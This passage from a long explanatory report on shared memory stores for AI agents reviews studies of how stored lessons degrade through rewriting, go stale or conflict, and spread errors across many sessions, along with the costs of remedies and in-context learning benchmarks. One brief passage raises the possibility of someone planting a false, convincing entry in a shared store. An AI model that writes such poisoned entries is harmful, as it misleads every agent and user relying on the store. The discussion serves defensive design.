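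Comparing the best score with the last one exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. GLM and DeepSeek each lost 11 of the 50 puzzles, which is probably too many for luck alone to explain. The same problem weakens a broader test, in which each of seven published memory systems declined from its best score in at least one setting. A decline measured this way can't be negative, so even a harmless system would usually show one. The sizes of the declines, which range from zero to 50 points, are more informative.

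A company can limit the damage by testing its store regularly and restoring the version that scored best. The version history in Claude Managed Agents would allow this.

### How correct solutions turn into bad lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the faulty entries to three causes, one of which is that models group tasks that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 was given 250 puzzles from all six families and ended with two entries, both about finding the most common shape. On a puzzle where only the largest object should remain, it kept the most common shape and passed two of ten tests, whereas it passed all ten without memory. The model can eventually tell the families apart. When it was free to keep raw examples, it stored some from all six families, but only after 568 examples. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different families.

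This is a particular concern for shared stores. Batches that mixed different kinds of task damaged the memory faster than batches of one kind, and many instances working on different jobs produce mixed batches. Updates also accumulate quickly. If a thousand instances each finish one task an hour and the store updates after every task, it updates 400 times in 24 minutes.

Another cause is that lessons lose their conditions, as in the example of the odd cent. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the memory 200 times. One useful lesson that disappeared was that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries opened with an instruction always to light up the target with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. The largest of three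 models that used the memory solved 41 tasks before the rewrites and 22 after them, compared with 19 without memory. A better rewriter might well have done less damage.

A single entry without a proper condition can hurt an agent's performance. A memory for WebShop, a simulated online shop, contained eight procedures, one of which was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared. It didn't define "suitable". When the researchers deleted this procedure, GPT-5.4 mini turned 181 pages instead of 421 and made 14 perfect purchases out of 50 instead of 7.

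Usage counts don't reliably expose such entries. In the ExpeL system, lessons collect votes, and the top entry in one run began with 28 votes as specific advice on examining one object with another. After many edits, it had become advice to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to any task but is too general to help. It had 99 votes by then, because votes for the old text carried over whenever the model replaced it.

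The remaining cause is a lack of variety in the tasks. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, it kept solving those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described the examples instead of the method. Similarly, a rule for heating objects in an ALFWorld memory covered only a mug going into a cabinet.

### Which part of an update does the damage

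To find out why one-by-one updates are so harmful, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do or see during an update. The scores below are for new puzzles after 400 updates. The model scored 38.6% without memory.

| What an update may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
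| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation, all solutions kept as code | 76.6% |

The model scored no lower with the worst of these memories than with no memory, but it lost nearly all of the 38-point gain that the same solutions gave in their original form.

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but banning it alone added only seven points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. Permission to delete added another 14, and hiding the old entries added 20. Bad old entries therefore seem to be the bigger problem, because they mislead the model as it writes new ones. When updates came only after every eight puzzles, hiding the old entries no longer helped, perhaps because errors passed through fewer updates.

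The paper attributes the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But full solutions described in words instead of code scored 70.4%, about the same as lessons that the model wrote once and never revised. The gap may therefore come from the missing code.

### Two systems that avoid full rewrites

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that a model rewrote in full at each step. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model cut it to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

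The ACE system updates its memory item by item and never has a model rewrite the whole thing. Each lesson is a separate item with an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it misled. After a task, ACE prompts the model once to draw lessons from the trajectory and again to turn them into a few new or changed items. An ordinary program then merges these into the memory and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

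On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it learned from correct answers, and to 57.2% when its only feedback was whether the agent's code ran properly. ACE depends on such feedback. On a test of labelling financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without the correct answers.

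ACE also helped in the later study, though usually less than the experience it was made from. On ALFWorld, over four repeats, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 51.6% of tasks without memory, 75.3% with ACE and 91.1% with a separate summary of each past run. On AppWorld, a version of ACE had the best score for two of the four models tested. But when Zhang, Lin and colleagues let it continue for 400 steps on AppWorld, its score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 points with Sonnet 5, so keeping lessons as separate items evidently doesn't prevent the decline.

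ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is simpler. A model judges whether a run succeeded and extracts a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. The system adds them to the store and doesn't revise them afterwards. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks. The table shows success on WebArena's website tasks and includes, for comparison, Synapse, a system that stores whole successful trajectories.

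| Model | No memory | Stored trajectories (Synapse) | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

On software repairs, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning from failures contributed to the gains. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The model judged its own runs correctly only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% led to similar results.

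In these tests, lessons clearly beat stored trajectories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found the opposite, but they did not test ReasoningBank, so no direct test has settled the disagreement. Length is one likely reason for the difference. The solution to a grid puzzle is a short program, while a trajectory through several websites is long and mostly irrelevant to the next task. In addition, the "trajectories" that did so well on ALFWorld and AppWorld were model-written summaries, one for each run. Both studies are thus consistent with writing a short account of each run and not rewriting it afterward.

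### Keeping the original episodes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes and letting the agent decide when to consolidate them. In their test, the agent had separate stores for raw solutions and lessons. After each batch of puzzles, it could keep a solution, delete an entry or write a lesson. It soon filled the solution store to its limit of 50 or 100 and wrote few lessons. The raw solutions accounted for nearly all the benefit, and the lessons alone were no better than no memory. An agent that could only keep and delete solutions did as well as one that could also write lessons.

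The benefit of the choice itself is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, it doubled accuracy compared with forced consolidation. But in ten repeats, agents with the choice scored 49.0% and agents without it 43.2% when updates followed every puzzle. When updates came after every eight puzzles, agents with the choice did worse, scoring 39.8% against 47.8%. Waiting longer between updates helped more reliably. Forced consolidation after every 32 puzzles reached 59.0%, presumably because it was then clearer which puzzles belonged together.

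Keeping every lesson can overfill the context. When the model added lessons without seeing the old ones, it accumulated almost five times as many entries and four times as much text as when it could see them, and the lessons eventually no longer fit. Deleting entries seems safe, and may be why ShareMem did better when it could revise and delete.

A sample of past runs can work almost as well as the full set. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini scored 91.1% with all the run summaries, 89.0% with 64 of them, and 76.8% with 16. Caching also lowers the cost of reading the same text repeatedly. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran ACE with GPT-5.1, the provider could reuse text from earlier requests for 91.8% of the input, which cut the input charge by 82.6%. The saving depends on the text staying the same, so a store that changes after every task would benefit less.

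Irrelevant text can lower a model's score even when it is inexpensive to read. Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded the context with unrelated, unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% with 99,000 tokens of padding, compared with 38.6% without memory in their main experiment. Increasing the padding to 790,000 tokens lowered its score by less than four more points. If the two tests are comparable, the first 99,000 tokens caused most of the drop.

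A warning to the model that reads the memory is easy to add and can help. The researchers had a program search for a better prompt to use with a memory damaged by ten rounds of updates, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. This works for puzzles, which come with examples to check against. An instance that reads "always put rounding differences last" has no such examples unless the lesson links to the original run. Storing that run on disk takes up no context until an instance opens it. But as with the saved histories of single tasks, the instance needs a reason to open it, so the lesson would have to keep at least enough of its condition, such as the words "accounting export", to show when the run is relevant.

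## Outdated, contradictory and wrong entries

A lesson can mislead its readers even if no model has rewritten it. The table shows four ways this can happen. The cycling example comes from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), and the other three come from *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | The entry | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when written | The task of looking at an object under a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp. | The agent has to be holding the object. It lit the lamp next to a vase and declared the task done. |
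| Correct once, now outdated | The user cycles to work every day. | The user has since broken a leg. |
| In conflict with another entry | A certain way of crafting items in Minecraft doesn't work. | Another entry recommends the same method, which does work. The agent followed the wrong entry. |
| Valid, but applied outside its scope | When a contact asks for information by text message, reply by text message. | The contact wanted an online order and a payment request. The agent also texted him a confirmation, which nobody had asked for, and failed the task. |

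All four entries look equally trustworthy, and the evidence against each is in a different place. The run that produced the lamp rule shows that the game continued after the lamp was lit. The broken leg comes up in a later conversation, and only the task shows that the contact wanted no reply. When two entries conflict, one may be wrong or outdated, or both may be right in different situations. In the billing program, for example, the odd cent goes on the last instalment when a bill is split into instalments, but on the first card when it is split between cards.

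### Outdated facts in STALE

STALE contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one outdated without openly contradicting it. A language model drafted the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. In the simpler kind, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder kind, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. Other conversation surrounds the two remarks, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

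The harder kind also occurs in company stores. If a new note says that the finance department has bought new accounting software, the lesson about the export may no longer hold, even though the note doesn't mention odd cents.

Each scenario has three queries, for a total of 1,200. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as one for a weekly commuting plan. The table averages results across the two kinds of scenario.

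| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
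| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

LightMem is an existing memory system, and Chao and colleagues developed CUPMem. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the nine models tested without a memory system. All nine are older than the GPT-6 series, and newer models may do better.

Some of STALE's scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had described life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. STALE counts this as evidence that the user has moved away from Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An agent could sensibly ask before changing the address.

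### Why recognizing an outdated fact isn't enough

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the outdated fact in 80.5% of direct questions but accounted for the change in only 63.0% of ordinary requests. A direct question identifies the fact to doubt. When asked for a commuting plan, the model has to work out on its own, while planning, that the broken leg affects the cycling. Requests that assume the old fact is still true are even harder, probably because models tend to accept what a user presents as true.

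To look for the cause, Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models. Attention is roughly how much a model draws on one part of a text while processing another. The models drew on both remarks when processing the query, but drew very little on the earlier remark when processing the later one. They had apparently not reconciled the two before the query arrived, so the answer depended on which remark the query favoured. The attention pattern is only a correlation, but it fits the scores.

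The memory system LightMem can have the same problem. Its search returned the new information for 67.8% of ordinary requests, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases. LightMem checks for outdated entries when new information arrives. It found the old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store as if they were valid.

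CUPMem resolves conflicts when new information arrives. It looks for old entries that the change could affect, directly or indirectly, and decides whether each is still current. When an old fact no longer holds and nothing has clearly replaced it, CUPMem marks it as unresolved so that the model can't rely on it. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mainly by improving its answers to queries that assumed the old fact was still true. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system, because the model still has to apply the information marked as current.

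### When a search returns both versions

If a store keeps the old fact beside the new one, the search program may return either. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with real facts that had changed, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. A question about his current team matches "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" about as well as the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". On 468 such questions, a similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

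Moving the newer of the top two results to first place cut this to 5%. But the old version nearly always stayed in the top five, where it could still mislead the model. Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first result for every question and differed only in whether outdated versions appeared further down. When the text showed no dates, the outdated versions lowered one model's accuracy by 29.5 points and another's by 65.6.

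Overwriting the old entry avoids this, but the system has to recognize that two sentences are about the same fact. When every sentence contained the full name, matching exact names put the current fact first 97% of the time. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 17%. A program that matched short forms to a list of full names raised it to 71%. This problem is likely in practice, because agents at a company could easily write "the accounting export", "the finance export" and "`legacy/`" for the same thing.

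Showing the dates helps only if they are right. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note together with the current value from an authoritative source. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, never followed the plain version of the note, but it followed the two versions that looked most recent 94% and 100% of the time. A date just one day later than the current value's was enough to cause a jump in that rate. The tests covered only small models, but the two larger ones relied on the date more than the two smaller ones did.

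A store can accidentally make an old fact look new if an instance copies the fact into a new entry and the store records only when the entry was saved. Recording when somebody last observed the fact would avoid this.

### How many failures memory entries cause

Lee and colleagues tested five memory systems with DeepSeek V4 Flash to find out how often entries cause an agent to fail a task. The tests covered household tasks, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and simulated apps. The researchers collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each failed run with a successful one and look for the cause.

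| Cause of the failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong entry | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a valid entry outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| It misread or misused a valid entry | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a valid entry but missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to any entry | 171 | 48% |

In 52% of the runs, the failure came from an entry the agent had followed. None of the causes is an outdated entry, presumably because the rules of the test environments don't change. A live project would also have failures from outdated entries.

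Bad luck may explain many of the remaining 48%. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, and it still has a 10% chance of failing the fourth attempt.

ExpeL keeps revising a shared list of rules, while AWM stores workflows from successful runs. Wrong entries caused 31 of the 101 failures with ExpeL but only 2 of the 68 with AWM. The mistake in the lamp rule came from an ExpeL edit. These results fit the evidence that repeated rewriting damages lessons, although the two systems also store different kinds of text.

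Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, lets agents check lessons against the runs they came from. After each practice run, a model writes up to three short lessons and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to the summary and the full trajectory. An agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its context and instructions to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

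| Memory | Average score | Regression | Gain above a rerun, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 9.7% (rerun) | |
| Lessons without links | 87.0% | 6.5% | 27 |
| The same lessons with links (WikiTrace) | 90.2% | 4.5% | 35 |

When rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of its attempts at tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs. A regression of 4.5% therefore doesn't show that memory caused those failures. Agents with lessons failed these tasks less often than agents without them, so the lessons seem to have prevented more failures than they caused.

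WikiTrace raised the average score by 10.7 points, of which 7.5 came from the lessons themselves and 3.2 from the links. WikiTrace beat the unlinked lessons on all eight sets of test tasks, though each system's average varied by about two points between trials.

Some of the 3.2 points may come from the prompt, which encourages agents to question the lessons. WikiTrace also did better in runs where agents never opened a source, and agents in those runs reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons.

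Access to the source helped most when an action had failed and the agent opened an old run to look up a specific fact. In those cases, WikiTrace scored 17 points higher than the unlinked lessons on the same tasks. In the Minecraft example, the agent opened the successful run, saw that the disputed method worked and completed the task.

Lessons from failed runs are especially useful to check. On the science and Minecraft tasks, agents learned more from failed runs than from successful ones, but they also risked learning the wrong explanation for a failure. On the Minecraft tasks, lessons only from failures caused a regression of 9.3% without links and 7.1% with them.

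WikiTrace put every lesson into the context, which was possible because each environment had only 38 to 54 practice runs. A company's store would be far larger, so agents would first have to find the right lessons.

### How agents copy and pass on errors

Agents also repeat errors in stored records of earlier work. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which helps when the stored output is right. The researchers tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, under four rules for what to store.

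| What the agent added to its memory | Questions about hospital records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing, although the difference was negligible for detecting network attacks. The best rule for choosing which runs to store requires knowing the correct answers, which companies seldom do for new work. Having a model approve runs is easier, but for the driving agent it didn't work well enough to make adding runs worthwhile.

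Xiong and colleagues also measured how errors build up by comparing the driving agent with a version given the same stored examples with the agent's outputs corrected. When the agent stored every run, the gap between the two widened over time, because runs that had copied an error became examples for later runs.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. An agent follows the rule, and the harness stores the run. Deleting the rule leaves that run in the store, where a model can later derive the same rule from it. The paper's system therefore stores only runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the agent old runs directly or writes guidance from them and discards the guidance afterwards.

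This system solved 59.9% of tasks on average across three models and three benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for agents that always read stored runs directly and 49.0% for agents with stored lessons. When guidance stayed in memory for later ALFWorld tasks, success with Llama 4 Scout fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while success with Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

These results are consistent with errors returning through stored runs, but they don't prove it. Wang and colleagues found that when a run had used a suspect rule, the rules derived from it were more often suspect too. But they called a rule suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it, so a series of difficult tasks could make both the old rule and the new one look bad.

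In a small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, deliberately wrong skills did surprisingly little damage. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 20% with wrong skills and 40% with correct ones. Most of the gap between wrong and correct skills therefore came from missing the benefit of the correct ones.

### One error in many sessions

Sharing an entry multiplies its effect. Suppose 1,000 sessions a day read a wrong entry, the agents follow it in 10% of them, and somebody corrects it after three days:

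1,000 sessions × 3 days × 10% = 300 affected sessions

The same error in the private notes of a user who runs five sessions a day would affect one or two of them. But a correction to the shared entry spreads as widely as the error did, protecting 100 sessions a day, and nobody has to track down separate copies.

If a wrong entry misleads 300 sessions in three days, a correct entry that agents follow just as often helps 300 sessions in the same time. The number of readers therefore doesn't change whether storing entries is worthwhile on average. If a correct entry saves each reader ten minutes and a wrong one wastes an hour, storing entries saves time overall only if more than six out of seven are correct. But checking an entry becomes more valuable as more instances read it. Ten minutes of review is a lot for a note that one instance will read, but it could stop a widely read entry from wasting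 300 hours.

How long an error lasts depends on whether anyone notices its effects. If an entry puts the leftover cent on the wrong instalment, the export rejects the invoice and somebody investigates. An entry that gives the wrong date format for customer 4417 turns 4 March into 3 April without triggering an error message. Once somebody finds the error, the company also has to work out which sessions acted on it, and a log of changes to the entry doesn't show that.

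Someone could also plant a false entry. It would spread in the same way, but its author would have tried to make it convincing, so the company can't rely on agents to notice it. The company has to record where each entry came from and control who can write to the store.

### What each remedy catches and costs

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Outdated entries, eventually | Entries that were wrong from the start, and changes before the date | Almost nothing to run, but it also removes correct entries |
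| Check on writing | Wrong entries, and old ones that a new entry replaces | Changes that nobody reports to the store | One check per entry |
| Check on reading | Outdated entries and those that don't fit the task | Anything the agent can't observe | A check each time an agent is about to use the entry |
| Link to the source | Lessons that the original run doesn't support, and some conflicts | Changes since that run | Storage and some extra reading |
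| Versions and rollback | Nothing until somebody notices a problem | Work already done on the basis of the entry | Storage and somebody's time |

Checking an entry when it is written usually takes the fewest tokens per reader. Suppose a check uses 2,000 tokens and 3,000 sessions read the entry. Checking it once before saving uses 2,000 tokens, while checking it in every session uses 6 million. If agents check the entry only when they are about to follow it, as in the 300 sessions above, the total is 600,000. WikiTrace's agents opened sources selectively like this, and their tasks cost 17% more than tasks with the same lessons but no links.

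Checking entries can improve an agent's performance, but a poor checker can be worse than none. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new skills before they entered the memory of an agent in a simulated shop, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Xiong and colleagues had their agents delete records that had led to poor results. Deletion raised accuracy in detecting network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against correct answers, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model judged them.

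No checker can foresee, when a lesson is stored, that the finance department will replace the export next month. A check on reading can catch such a change if the agent can reach the evidence, as with the code citations in GitHub's Copilot. A link to the source doesn't reveal the change, because an agent that opens the old instalment run will see the export rejecting an invoice even if the company has since stopped using that export. It therefore works best to check a lesson both when it is stored, to establish whether it was ever right, and when it is read, to establish whether it still is.

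Deleting rarely used entries mainly saves space. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the hospital agent rarely retrieved, the store shrank by 80%, from 1,881 records to 379, and accuracy fell by one point. Copilot automatically deletes entries after 28 days without use, but it would be safer to recheck an entry when it expires.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making deletions reversible where possible, because deleting too early can remove context an agent still needs. But restoring an old version of one entry doesn't correct other entries that depend on it. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory system that records these dependencies, so one update can change the status of all the affected entries while the store keeps the old ones as history. The benchmark supplied the initial links between entries. In a company's store, a model would have to find them, and it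 would probably miss some, such as the link between new accounting software and a rule about odd cents.

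## What an instance can learn by reading alone

Reading about a job doesn't always enable an instance to do it, even when the entries are correct and current. Suppose a new instance starts work on the billing program with every relevant entry in its context. It can learn from one line that customer 4417 writes the month first in dates. A procedure, such as splitting an invoice and running the export to check the result, takes more lines, but an agent that has done it can write them. An experienced bookkeeper can tell when an invoice looks wrong, but may find it hard to explain how. She learned this through practice, and a store can hold only as much of that judgment as someone can put into words.

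### Tasks that come with all the new knowledge they need

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models use new knowledge when the context contains everything they need. Experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,400 tokens, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so what it had learned in training was rarely enough.

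| What the context contains | Example | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The laws and precedents of a fictional country | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| A system of rules | A new programming language | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| A procedure | The manual for a fleet of delivery drones | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| Data or a simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 18.1% | 15.1% |

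GPT-5.1 scored highest of the ten models, at 23.7% overall, and the average was 17.2%. In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver hazardous goods in gusting wind and demands a command that skips the safety checks. The manual contains no such command, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one. But its safe alternative left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

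A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a response must meet all of them to solve it. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would solve only about 43% of such tasks. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model learned almost nothing from the context.

The latest ranking gives little information about the newest models. AnotherWrapper's leaderboard, *Cl Bench* (2026), put Hy3 first on 1 December 2026 with 23.8%. Hy3 comes from Tencent, which helped to build the benchmark. The ranking omits the GPT-6 series and GPT-5.1, which would come second. Newer models don't always do better. In the original test, GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below its predecessor, GPT-5.1.

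### Why models break rules they have read

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements in CL-bench but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. The model failed 281 tasks by a single requirement each, and counting those tasks as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

Three quarters of the single misses concerned local rules about what makes an answer acceptable. For example, a context may require a particular warning in a log whenever an event number is missing. A model that detects the missing number but words the warning differently still fails.

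Nearly all of these rules are in the context, but a reader could infer only 23% of them from the request alone. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94% of those the benchmark checks. The model could evidently find and understand the rules but often failed to apply them while working on something else.

Zhong and colleagues then had the model write such a list, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and fix any violations. This raised the score to 28.1%. Twelve other methods, including better searching and self-correction, each added less than one point. The improvement is useful but modest. Even with the list and the check, GPT-5.1 broke about a quarter of the rules about the order of steps.

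A harness could use the same method with a memory file or skill by having the instance list the rules that apply to its task before it starts. In the billing program, this might keep an instance that has read the rule about odd cents from forgetting it while concentrating on refunds.

### Judgment and messy records

CL-bench has two groups of legal tasks. In one, the model has to find and apply explicit provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of these. In the other, it has to weigh evidence and give advice. All the models did substantially worse on these, Qwen 3 Max by more than 25 points. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result fits the bookkeeper's case. A page of text conveys a rule more easily than the judgment to handle situations the rules don't settle.

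Models also had trouble working out a rule for themselves. They solved only 11.8% of tasks on average in the contexts with data or simulations. An instance that reads raw trajectories from a shared store often faces this kind of problem, because the trajectories record what happened but not the lesson.

Everyday records are no easier to learn from. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on group chats, scattered notes, activity logs and similar material. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. In group chats, models often confused who was who, which matters for a company that wants its agents to learn from workplace conversations.

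With less demanding scoring, the results look better. *LongSocialBench* (2026) gives models whole online discussion threads and measures the accuracy of their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% across six abilities, and 66.7% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, which scored about 39% either way.

Finding evidence and applying new information can also be separate strengths. *CLBench-V* (2026) tests them at different levels, using charts, maps, scanned pages and other images. Of six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was best at finding evidence and learning new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus was best at applying new information. The best overall score was only 0.28.

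### How the length of the context affects accuracy

On CL-bench, models solved fewer tasks as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs over 120,000 tokens than on inputs under 15,000. It is unclear what the longest group contains, since Dou and colleagues elsewhere give 65,000 tokens as the maximum input.

Some of the decline may come from harder tasks. Models did worst on contexts with data or simulations, which average 16,700 tokens, about twice the length of those with specialist knowledge. *CL-bench Life* found no strong link between length and success, although its contexts range from 5,400 to 170,800 tokens.

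A better test keeps the tasks the same and changes only the amount of surrounding text. The experiment that padded GPT-5.4's context with unrelated puzzles did roughly this, and its result suggests that length itself does some harm, at least when the added text is irrelevant. When the added text is relevant, its benefit may outweigh the harm from a longer context.

### What happens when researchers alter the memories

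An agent may do better with lessons in its context without using their content. If it does rely on the content, changing that content should change the agent's performance. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering the memories of agents in four existing systems, using 13 models and nine sets of tasks. They emptied stored trajectories, shuffled their steps, or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed lessons, corrupted them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless characters.

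When Zhao and colleagues tampered with trajectories, agents usually succeeded much less often, but tampering with lessons seldom made much difference. With ReasoningBank, which gives agents only lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on four groups of website tasks when the researchers removed the lessons, but about as well when they replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless characters. Some of the eight-point gain that ReasoningBank's developers measured for this model may therefore have had little to do with the lessons' content.

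An agent may ignore a corrupted lesson because it recognizes that the lesson is bad, so that result alone doesn't prove that agents ignore good lessons. The result with meaningless characters is stronger evidence, because they contain no advice and any benefit from good advice should have disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague or don't suit the task. They examined cases where an agent failed with lessons but succeeded without them. On shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lessons distracted the agent from its goal in 45% of these failures. In another 32%, the agent relied on an assumption that didn't match the page, and in the rest it reached a conclusion too early.

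Models may also give too little weight to lessons. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output on household tasks. The lessons had little influence at any stage of processing, while the record of the current task dominated the later stages. The measure is an average per token, so the lessons' short length doesn't explain their low influence.

On some tasks, a model needs no memory. On one set of 100 questions that required combining several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its normal memory and 63 with irrelevant trajectories.

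A general remark about planning carefully gives an agent much less to follow than a puzzle strategy, which lists specific steps, or an instruction file, which has the authority of a user's request. This may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the evidence that agents follow outdated instruction files and bad puzzle strategies.

The tests by Lee and colleagues also suggest that content matters when lessons are specific. On unfamiliar Minecraft crafting tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 56.3% without memory, 51.0% with rules written by ExpeL and 73.0% with the short lessons from Lee and colleagues' method. Both memories came from the same practice runs. If agents benefited merely from having some text in the prompt, the two memories should have worked about equally well. In customer service, the short lessons gave no benefit (85.1%, compared with 86.8% without memory), perhaps because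 they contained little that was new to the model.

### Reading the text or training on it

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new material, would put the knowledge into the weights. Dou and colleagues argue that supplying the knowledge in the context is better because the model can use it immediately, whereas fine-tuning is expensive and can damage what the model already knows. They didn't measure this. A fair test would let one copy of a model read a manual, train another copy on the same manual, and compare the two on new tasks. It would also check whether the trained copy got worse at other work.

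Training is useful for teaching judgment that is hard to put into words, because suitable examples and feedback can change how a model responds without anyone stating the rule, as happens when Hinton's copies average their weight changes. To teach the same judgment through text, a writer has to state the rule or show enough cases for the reader to infer it.

The costs can be compared with a simple formula. Let F be the cost of training and testing, L the length of the text in tokens, s the number of times the model processes it in a session, and c the price per token. Training becomes cheaper after

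N = F / (L × s × c)

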